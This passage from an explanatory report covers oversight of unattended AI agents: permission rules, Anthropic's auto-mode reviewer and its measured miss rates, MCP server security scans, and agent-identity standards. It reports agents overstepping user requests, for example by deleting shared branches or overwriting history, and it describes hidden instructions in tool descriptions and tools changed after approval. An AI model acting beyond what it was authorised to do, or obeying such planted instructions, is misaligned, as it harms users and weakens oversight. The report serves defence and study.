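Both companies have since given up some usefulness for tighter limits. According to ynet, OpenAI's most advanced models now practise web searches on saved pages during training. The company still needs some outside connections to run and supervise the work. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents, as UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports, citing TechCrunch.

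A business cannot do the same with an agent whose job is to send email, but it can test the sandbox at the start of every run. A short script could try to write a file outside the permitted folders and contact an address not on the list, then cancel the job if either attempt succeeded. Anthropic's instructions include such a test, run manually, and GitLab describes an automated job that prints evidence of what its sandbox blocks. The test would take little time and would catch a sandbox that had failed to start.

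Someone also has to monitor the run, and strong isolation can make this harder. Companies that considered Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. For a small business, the logs help only if the owner reads them or pays for software that can stop a run while she is asleep.

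## Permission prompts and automated approval

Sandboxing does not settle whether an assistant should send a reminder at all, so an owner who supervises the assistant decides by answering a permission prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the section of the July specification on tool calls, recommends that applications keep "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". It also recommends that they show users which tools the model can use, and each call's inputs before the call is sent.

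Specification writers use "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations that a developer can set aside with good reason. The maintainers use "SHOULD" here, as they did in the same sentence of the first version of the Model Context Protocol in November 2024. An unsupervised agent therefore goes against their advice but complies with the protocol.

### Deny, ask and allow

An assistant that required approval for every action would be tiresome to use, so applications let users set permission rules in advance. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the call run without a prompt. The application enforces these rules, so they apply even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

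Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow rule therefore does not override a broad one that is checked earlier. If a programmer denies every command for Amazon's cloud services but allows the one that lists files, Claude Code blocks the listing command too.

Other products use a different order. Docker's agent software checks allow rules before ask rules. Suppose the owner allows every tool on her email server, but adds an ask rule for sending and a deny rule for deleting.

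| Proposed call | Matching rules | Claude Code in manual mode | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Allow | Runs | Runs |
| Send an email | Ask and allow | Asks | Runs |
| Delete an email | Deny and allow | Blocks | Blocks |
| Make a refund through the billing server | None | Asks | Usually asks |

If she moved from Claude Code to Docker and copied her rules across, the agent would start sending emails without asking.

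Rules for shell commands also have gaps because Claude Code compares them with the text of the command. A rule against commands beginning with "git push" misses a push with an option between "git" and "push". Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold.

A deny rule can also check a tool's inputs. For example, GitGuardian's manage_incident tool can both assign and ignore security incidents, and a user could block only the calls that ignore one. For MCP tools, however, the user has to supply this kind of rule when starting Claude Code, because Claude Code skips it if it is in a settings file.

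The developer of an MCP server can require a person's approval for a tool by marking it as needing user interaction. Claude Code then asks the user even if an allow rule matches. The mark is Anthropic's addition to MCP, so other hosts may ignore it.

Developers who use Anthropic's kit to build their own agents get the same kinds of rules. Anthropic says that when the rules leave a call undecided, the kit can pass it to a function in the developer's program. That function could display a prompt or approve or deny the call automatically, so the permission system can work without a person.

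### How people answer prompts

A prompt in Claude Code shows the proposed command with a short description. The user can approve it once, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, or refuse. If she stops the prompts for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves an allow rule for all later sessions in that project. An approval given in a supervised session can therefore remove a check from an unsupervised run weeks later.

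In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March it had reported 93%. Users approve only 61% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If 97 out of 100 proposed commands were harmless and useful, a careful reader would approve 97 of them. A plan also gives the user more to disagree with, since there are usually several reasonable ways to do a job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions, using a model to list the decisions in each. It estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who reads plans closely and approves commands with little scrutiny may be focusing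 where she can contribute most. But a sound plan can still include a command that deletes the wrong files.

The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at least once bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

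Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete or upload files. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case almost everyone with a rule has a broad one, or only of users who have written a rule, in which case about half do.

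Cursor, which makes a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's, has noticed the same fatigue. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor's Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Like Anthropic, Cursor offers automated review as the remedy.

For many users, then, the realistic alternative to automated approval was no approval at all.

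### More freedom with experience

Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the model does after one message from the user.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each step. Part of the increase may also occur because users who have switched prompts off can only stop an action by interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* considers the rise too small to say that experienced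 users intervene much more.

The growth in auto-approval has other possible explanations besides trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have needed a while to find the setting. People who were uncomfortable with the product may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

The study also measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggested to Anthropic that existing models could already work more independently than users allowed.

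Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In the copy of the study republished by The Greek Courier, Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, companies could get longer unsupervised runs by changing permission settings, without waiting for better models.

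For comparison, Anthropic cites METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The study warns against comparing this figure directly with a 45-minute turn, in a passage quoted by Ftrain. METR's figure measures how long a person would need rather than how long the model runs, so a model might finish a five-hour task in 45 minutes. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, so failing half the tasks may be acceptable there but not when an agent is emailing customers.

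The sessions with full auto-approval also don't show how much work people could leave unattended, because a programmer who switches off prompts may still be at her desk, ready to interrupt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, as tasks become more complex, Claude pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it. An overnight run has neither check unless somebody is available to interrupt the model or answer its questions.

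### What auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, its version of automated approval, as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the existing permission prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away. The main alternative was to switch off all checks.

In auto mode, the user's deny and ask rules still apply. Claude Code normally lets the model read files and edit those in the project folder without review, since a programmer can usually undo such edits. A second model reviews most other actions before they run, including shell commands and calls to connectors. Claude Code also suspends allow rules broad enough to let any code run, so auto mode is stricter than manual mode for someone with such a rule.

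The review assesses how much harm an action could do and whether the user authorised it. The examples below come from Anthropic's documentation and its accounts of real sessions.

| The user's request | The model's proposed action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up old branches | Delete branches from the shared repository | Block, since she may have meant only her local copies |
| Cancel my job | Cancel the job with the most similar name | Block, since it could be someone else's |
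| Set up read-only access to billing data | Grant full administrative access | Block, since this goes far beyond the request |
| Force-push this branch, replacing its history | Do exactly that | Allow, since she named the action and its target |

A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that such a limit can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. A deny rule is more reliable. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, remain blocked even if the user asks for them.

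When an action is blocked, the model is told why and usually looks for another way to do the job. The permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode also encourages the model to keep working without asking the user for clarification.

Auto mode reviews whether an action is dangerous or exceeds the request, but it doesn't check the work itself. If the owner asks the invoice agent to send reminders to late payers and it proposes an email to Hartley Ltd, the email fits her request. She might remember that Hartley paid by cheque that morning, but an automated check could not detect the payment unless somebody had recorded it.

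### Error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode missed nine of these (17%).

When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually only has to try again. If errors are independent, a run with 100 tool calls has about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. If every wrong block ended the run, auto mode would be useless for long jobs.

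The figure for missed actions is much less certain because it rests on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses it examined, auto mode had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

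The effect of a 17% miss rate depends on how often such actions arise. If a model proposes one such action per 1,000 runs, auto mode would let one through about every 5,900 runs. That is once in 16 years for a single nightly job, but roughly once a day for a company whose 550 employees each start ten runs a day.

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, worked in a test environment and approved or refused actions as usual. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded the tester's answer, and the command never ran. Anthropic then gave auto mode the same commands.

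| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, slightly more than auto mode alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

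Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely than careful readers to reach 50 prompts.

The experiment probably underestimates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had no files to lose, and a programmer would probably look harder at a command that could delete her company's database. But she would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, so both people and software should have found them easier to recognise than the ambiguous cases in the March test.

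Individual testers could also differ widely from the 13.6% average. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the results would look the same whether all of them were careless most of the time or a seventh of the testers were always careful. A user who reads every prompt might still do better than auto mode. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, when it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

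Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. The users had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database.

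Anthropic did not assign these users to a mode at random, and people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the software flags one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. With the same percentages, there would be about 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 7.2 per 100,000 in auto mode, so auto mode would have the higher rate overall.

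All these results come from the company that sells the product. Together, they are good evidence that auto mode is better than inattentive clicking, but weak evidence that it causes fewer accidents in ordinary use. An outside group could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning programmers to use auto mode or permission prompts on their own projects, and counting accidents per hour of work.

### From option to default

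In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode for people who would otherwise have switched off all checks, and for work where careful approval took more time than it was worth. By August, it had decided that most users were better off with auto mode. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another mode.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. The evidence Anthropic published in August concerned Claude Code, whose users mostly do technical work in projects where they can undo many changes. The company says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the tests do not measure how well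 auto mode handles an office worker's email and calendar.

In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or in Microsoft's VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use a special configuration for health data. Runs started by a script begin in manual mode, where Claude Code refuses anything that would need approval. A developer can turn on auto mode for such a run with one setting. If auto mode then repeatedly blocks an action, the run continues without that action, whereas in March it would have ended.

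Anthropic has also adapted some prompts for users who are away. If the model tries to delete an essential folder, such as the user's home folder, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal and waits two minutes for an answer. If no one answers, it refuses the command and tells the model what to do instead, so the rest of the work can continue.

OpenAI offers a similar check for Codex, called Auto-review. Osmani writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that it gives a separate reviewer agent final approval over borderline actions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor now have comparable products, so developers no longer have to build automated approval from scratch.

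*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives an example of the work this saves. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building his own check. It asked a small model about each action, approved the routine 90% automatically, and sent the rest to a person through Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

Zhou now also uses auto mode for unattended work. His team's agents run experiments to improve the measured performance of Nuro's driving software. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests (proposed code changes). This job suits automated approval because the agent can measure its own progress and a person can review the results in the morning. At Gusto, a business software company, unattended jobs compile daily notes from several workplace services.

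Anthropic reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Much of this increase follows directly from removing the prompts. The company also found that people at its Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but they chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway.

Automated approval adds some computing cost. Anthropic stopped charging for the checks on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August, but they can still add to the bills of Enterprise and API customers. In the earlier formula, auto mode slightly raises m, the cost of model computing, and removes much of s, the cost of supervision. Anthropic developed auto mode for people who were tired of prompts, but it also benefits owners of unsupervised agents.

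The customers in Vorwerck's article still check some actions themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, checks each tool call by hand when he works on live systems. Zhou reads Claude's reviews of other people's code before they go out. Users can keep such a check in auto mode by adding an ask rule, which Anthropic says always brings up a prompt.

Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the health company Garner Health, has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to communicate with people on his behalf. With the same restriction, the invoice agent could find the overdue bills and draft the reminders overnight, but the owner would still have to send them in the morning.

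## Security faults and oversight in the shared layer

The person or automated check that approves a tool call normally relies on the tool's name, description and inputs, and does not read the code behind it. That code usually belongs to someone else and may serve thousands of other people's agents, all of which are exposed to any fault in it.

### One fault, many agents

In the earlier example, five AI applications reached 40 services through either 200 separate adapters or 45 shared programs. Suppose each program has a 2% chance of developing a serious fault in a year. The separate adapters would have about four faults a year on average, each affecting one application's link to one service. The shared programs would average 0.9 faults, but a faulty server affects all five applications, and a faulty client affects one application's links to all 40 services. The expected number of affected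 links rises from four to eight because each link depends on two programs instead of one.

The shared programs would therefore have to be half as likely to fail as the private adapters to do equally well. That seems achievable, since more users report faults and can share the cost of a security review. Shared programs also need fewer repairs. If the billing company runs the server, one repair protects every customer at once, but if customers run their own copies, each has to install the new version, and an unattended job may keep using the old one for months.

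*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes a client-side fault in the coding application Cursor. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always called the one listed first, regardless of which one the model had chosen. Any Cursor agent connected to two email servers whose tools shared a name could have sent messages from the wrong account. Li and Gao reported the fault to Cursor, which could fix it with one correction for everyone who installed the update.

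Shared faults also change the timing of losses. If 10,000 businesses run the nightly invoice job, and each agent has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of emailing the wrong customers, about ten businesses will have a problem on a typical night. If instead the agents never fail separately, but the server they share has a one-in-1,000 chance each night of misdirecting everyone's email, the average is still ten businesses a night. But all 10,000 now have the problem on the same night, about once every three years. Each owner's expected loss, pL in the earlier formula, is the same in both cases, but an insurer or an email company would find the second much harder to deal with.

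Stein raises the same concern about models. Many agents run on the same few models, so one bad update could cause failures at many companies at the same time. He also mentions possible "agent bank runs", in which many financial agents withdraw money at once. He describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

Some harm occurs even when a tool works as its developer intended, so repairing a server does not prevent it. According to Stein, criminals have already used general-purpose tools for espionage and manipulated agents into handing over cryptocurrency.

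### What the scans found

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the whole official MCP registry in August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers. Kraishan could obtain source code for 14,353 of them, about two-thirds, and searched it automatically for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness.

Such a program raises many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, 42 of each kind. Only 56% were right. The table uses the results for each kind to correct the program's figures.

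| Weakness | Servers flagged | Findings confirmed by hand | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper authentication | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Installs other people's code without fixing the version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Could run part of a request as a command | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Has broader permissions than it needs | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
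| Handles passwords or keys carelessly | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Passes the caller's credential to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Has hidden instructions in a tool's description | 0% | None to check | None |

The program found at least one high-severity weakness in 11.1% of the scanned servers. After correction, the share is about 7.6%, and nearly all of those servers are open to the network. Without the correction, the risk that a server will run part of a request as a command would look six times as common as it probably is.

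The corrected figures are still uncertain. One person did all the checking, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. The true share of open servers could plausibly be between 5.4% and 7.9%. The program also misses some problems. Kraishan inspected 120 files that it had passed and found a real weakness in two.

Most of the open servers accept connections from any network address, accept requests from any website, or have authentication switched off. Kraishan attributes this to the templates developers start from, where these settings are the easiest choice. Safer defaults in a few popular templates would protect many future servers, but existing ones would stay open until their developers changed the settings.

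In an earlier study, Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in June and July 2025. They ran their own scanner on servers from four of the registries and found 833 with exploitable flaws. That is 2.7% of the roughly 31,000 servers from which the scanner could extract tools, a fairer figure than 1.2% of all listings. The 2.7% figure may count a server twice if two registries listed it. Li and Gao checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and found four false alarms.

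The 2.7% figure from 2025 and the 7.6% figure from 2026 mostly measure different flaws, so the difference does not show that servers became less safe. Li and Gao looked for flaws in code that a tool's inputs could reach, whereas most of the servers in Kraishan's figure lacked proper authentication. In the closest matching category, commands hidden in requests, Kraishan's corrected figure is only 0.18%. Kraishan warns that differences between such studies may come from their scanners as much as from the servers.

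The studies disagree most about hidden instructions in tool descriptions, which can make a model act against its user. Kraishan found none, but the method could detect only obvious cases, so this is weak evidence that the attack is rare. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them built to demonstrate the attack. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 running servers in July 2026 and flagged 47, or 11%. The results may differ because a running server can return a description that does not appear in its published code, because servers reachable from the open internet differ from those in the registry, or because the scanners used different criteria for hidden instructions.

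### From a flaw to a harm

These figures don't measure harm. Kraishan did not run any of the servers or try to break into them, so a flagged pattern may be in code that no attacker can reach. A server without authentication is much safer on a laptop behind an office firewall than on the open internet.

Many flagged servers may also have hardly any users. The median server in the registry has one star on GitHub, and 7,156 have none. Popularity is still a poor guide to safety. The program found high-severity weaknesses in 7.5% of servers in the top tenth by stars, compared with 11.1% of all servers, so an owner who chooses only popular servers reduces the chance of picking one with such a weakness by about a third.

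If she picked five servers from the registry at random, the chance that at least one had a genuine high-severity weakness would be about one in three. To estimate her yearly loss, she would also need to know how often attackers exploit such weaknesses and how much damage those attacks do.

### Servers that change after approval

A server that was safe when the owner approved it may not stay that way. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same name and other identifiers.

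Most of these changes were probably harmless. About nine in ten of the servers had rewritten their registry description, which is limited to 100 characters, and even a spelling correction would count. More importantly, 370 servers (4.2%) kept the same name but moved their online address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most had changed hosting company, but neither the registry nor an AI application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

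The 40.6% also leaves out some important changes, because the registry does not record tool definitions (the names, descriptions and inputs that the model reads). A developer could therefore change what a tool does without altering anything in the registry. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, noted in March that the clients then in use did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

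A server's developer can change what a tool does after a user has approved it. Someone who uses an assistant for an afternoon is unlikely to encounter such a change, and may notice an odd request in a permission prompt. An agent that runs for months is much more likely to encounter one. If its owner has saved an allow rule for list_invoices, the rule will still match after the tool's behavior changes. Automated approval may stop a suspicious call, but it cannot detect what the server does with an ordinary one.

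*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how quickly the official registry changes by comparing 120 copies of it from an 89-day period ending in July 2026. About 11.9% of entries changed in some way within 30 days, and 3.3% had a changed description. Among entries observed often enough to judge, three-quarters never changed, while the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes.

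Over the full 89 days, about 19% of entries changed, although Bharti considers this figure less reliable. If the invoice agent used five typical servers whose entries changed independently, the chance of at least one changing in that time would be about 65%. Most such changes would be routine updates, but in a nightly run nobody would look at them.

Kraishan recommends pinning: the application records a server's address and a checksum of its code when the user first approves it, then warns the user if either changes. MCP's skills extension already ties approval to exact files in this way. Pinning works best for servers on the user's machine. The company behind a remote server can change the server's code without changing its address or tool descriptions, so the application cannot detect the change.

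Pinning can also delay fixes. If the owner reviews updates once a month, her agent will run with a known flaw for about 15 days on average after a fix comes out. Automatic updates would install the fix the same night, but they would install a malicious update just as quickly. Li and Gao found that the applications they tested in 2025 accepted new tool descriptions without checking them.

A registry could do the checking for everyone. Bharti recommends reviewing a description again whenever it changes, and counted about 39 changes a day among nearly 19,000 entries. If each review took five minutes, one person could do them all in just over three hours a day. This works better than concentrating on servers with a history of changes, because reviewing the 5% that had changed most would catch only about a fifth of the known servers that later changed their descriptions. But these reviews would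 not cover the live tool definitions, which matter more.

Frequent changes may still be a useful warning sign. In Kraishan's data, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. The changes probably don't cause the weaknesses, but careless developers may be responsible for both.

Registries also need to check who controls each listing. Li and Gao found 516 listings that depended on GitHub account names their owners had given up. A stranger could register one of these names and publish a different server under the old listing, and people who installed it would believe they were getting the original.

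### Using the shared layer for oversight

Many agents use the same connections, so a company or regulator can also monitor or stop them there. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes building "agent infrastructure", systems outside an agent that shape how it interacts with the world. The paper compares training a model to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras.

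They give this infrastructure three functions. The table matches each to parts that already exist.

| Function | What Chan and colleagues propose | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: linking actions and information to an agent, its user or someone else | Agent IDs, certificates, links to a legally responsible person | Registry entries for servers, client credentials for agents | An identity that follows an agent from one service to another |
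| Shaping interactions | Separate channels for agents, ways for others to intervene | Gateways, proxies, permission rules | Control over agents that use ordinary websites |
| Detecting and remedying harm | Incident reports, ways to undo actions | Logs, shut-off controls, payment reversals | Undo for most connectors, reports from other people's agents |

A registry entry identifies a server but not the agent that calls it. Client credentials identify the agent, but only to the service that accepts them. Chan and colleagues point out that ordinary access tokens cannot link an agent's activity across services, or link a helper agent to the agent that created it. Their proposed agent ID would give each running copy of an agent a unique identifier, with information such as who is responsible for it. If the invoice agent split its work among ten helpers and one of them flooded a customer's inbox,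 the owner could be traced through the ID.

An attacker who obtained the system's logs could learn which agents handle valuable accounts and which services they use. Linking agents to people also makes anonymous activity, including whistleblowing, harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's identity and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal investigations.

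A company can control what agents do by routing their tool calls through a gateway, a program that checks calls against the company's rules, logs them and forwards those it permits. If a billing server turns out to be unsafe, an administrator can block it once at the gateway instead of changing the settings of 200 agents. The request headers added in MCP's July revision make this easier. Anthropic's GitHub proxy does a similar job for a single service.

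Services can also give agents a separate point of access, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If malicious text were spreading from agent to agent, the service could close this channel while people continued to use the website. A company that runs an MCP server already has something close to an agent channel, but it cannot make agents use it, because an agent with a browser can use the website instead. Chan and colleagues recommended encouraging agent channels early, while agents still had difficulty with websites designed for people. That opportunity appears to be shrinking, judging by Stein's figures on browser tools.

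If the gateway fails, every agent behind it may stop, and someone who breaks into it could see all the agents' traffic. A company should also test its shut-off before needing it, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed during the September 2026 incident.

Companies may not provide enough oversight on their own. Chan and colleagues note that an AI company could be reluctant to let users restrict activities that earn it money, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements.

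Incident reports would help with agents that no company can monitor. If someone runs an agent on their own computer, the people and agents that deal with it may be the only ones to notice any harm it causes. Chan and colleagues would let agents file reports too, but whoever received them would need to filter out false ones, since agents could produce convincing reports in large numbers.

Undoing an action works well in some fields and not at all in others. Banks can reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can undo the disclosure of one customer's invoice to another. An easy undo may also make people less careful, because an agent's owner has less reason to supervise it if someone else pays to reverse its mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest charging owners an insurance premium or making them pay part of each loss.

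These measures differ in how much they depend on other people adopting them. The small-business owner can benefit immediately from an undo button or a gateway, even if nobody else has one, but an agent ID does little for her until the services she uses recognise it.

### Monitoring tools for financial regulators

Regulators can learn from public tools before agents cause harm. Stein's count of payment servers came from a trial that is part of ongoing work between the UK's AI Security Institute, where he works, and the Bank of England. If the count suggests a new trend, officials could ask companies for interviews or usage data.

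Public tools can give several months' warning of what major AI assistants will add. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. This is a single example, and Stein does not report how often a public tool appears without wider adoption.

The method misses private servers, including any that a bank builds for its own agents, and those may handle much larger sums than a hobbyist's cryptocurrency tool. It also can't detect payments made through a browser, because the server appears in the data only as a general-purpose tool. If agents start writing their own tools as they need them, those tools may leave no public record.

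Even for public servers, Stein's data do not show whether an agent has used a payment tool to pay anyone. The labels for which servers could make payments are also imperfect. A model assigned them, and six human checkers agreed with it 83% of the time. After correcting for chance, the agreement score was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect.

A regulator worried about financial stability would need data on the payments agents make. Stein suggests tracking what share of transactions agents make, whether those transactions are concentrated in particular markets or times of day, and whether many agents act alike. Banks and payment companies could supply this data only if they could recognise an agent's payment, so the monitoring would depend partly on agent identifiers.

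### Official standards

In the United States, most official work on agent identity comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards and guidance. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research.

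NIST work of this kind is not binding, according to the law firm Pillsbury, although it often influences what supervisors expect and what organisations require from suppliers. A company that ignores it breaks no law but might lose a government contract. The Mondaq article therefore overstates the legal force of the launch when it calls the launch the moment when agent risk became "a regulatory compliance obligation".

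NIST also published a concept paper on agent identity that month. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper mainly proposes that organisations treat each agent as an identifiable entity instead of letting it run anonymously under shared credentials. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the paper draws on existing standards such as OAuth. The concept paper excludes systems that consist only of a language model.

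The paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST staff then began a series of articles. In the first, *Back to the Future*, published in August, Fisher (2026) argued that agents need the same identity foundation as people and other software. In October, Booth (2026) and three co-authors set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. People should become involved when the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

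The nightly invoice agent would fail the first of these requirements if it ran under its owner's token. Client credentials would solve that problem but would not limit the agent to one customer's account at a time. Biometric Update reports that NIST thinks preventing confused-deputy attacks requires combining several of the principles.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide. An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the project's title now refers to "SI agents".

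Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published a governance framework for agentic AI, which Stein cites in his discussion of action space.

NIST has also issued a playbook on rogue agents. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the playbook for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". An agent's operator may overlook what victims need. Victims may not notice a break-in, as happened in Anthropic's test incidents, and those that do must find out who runs the agent before they can ask them to stop it.

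## Running agents with no one present, and what it costs

Someone using an assistant starts the work, keeps a computer running, waits for slow services to finish, and answers when the application needs a decision. To run an agent with no one present, developers have had to find a substitute for each of these jobs.

### Starting a run

The simplest way to run an agent with no user present is to call it from a script. If a developer adds "-p" and a prompt to the command that opens Claude Code, the program does the work, prints the result and exits. Its exit code shows whether the run failed, so the script can respond differently to success and failure.

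Anthropic warns that Claude Code, when run unattended, connects to the MCP servers listed in a project folder without asking whether the user trusts the folder or approves the servers. If a programmer downloads a stranger's project and schedules a nightly run on it, Claude Code will connect to whatever servers the stranger listed.

A "bare" mode ignores the folder's settings and the user's subscription login. Anthropic plans to make it the default for these runs. To use Anthropic's own service in bare mode, the user has to supply an API key, which generally means paying per token instead of a monthly fee.

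Claude Code's cloud scheduled tasks can start in three ways, and Anthropic lets users combine them:

- A schedule starts the task at set times, at most once an hour.
- A GitHub trigger starts it when something happens in a code repository, such as a new pull request.
- An API trigger starts it when another program sends a web request with the task's secret token.

With an API trigger, a billing system could start the invoice job as soon as a payment became overdue. The request can include text, such as the customer's name. Claude Code labels this text as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. Someone who stole the token could therefore start runs but would find it harder to control what they do. An owner who wrote "do whatever the message asks" in the saved prompt would lose that protection.

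Triggers can also fail without anyone noticing. GitHub events above an hourly limit don't start a run. If the user's GitHub connection has expired, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then switches itself off.

MCP doesn't yet have a standard way for a server to start an agent. The Model Context Protocol Blog explains that since the July revision, a server may request input from the client only while handling one of the client's requests, so that a user is "never prompted out of nowhere". This works when a user is present, but a billing server that detects an overdue invoice at midnight has to wait until an agent sends it a request. MCP's August roadmap made events started by servers a priority.

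### Waiting for slow work

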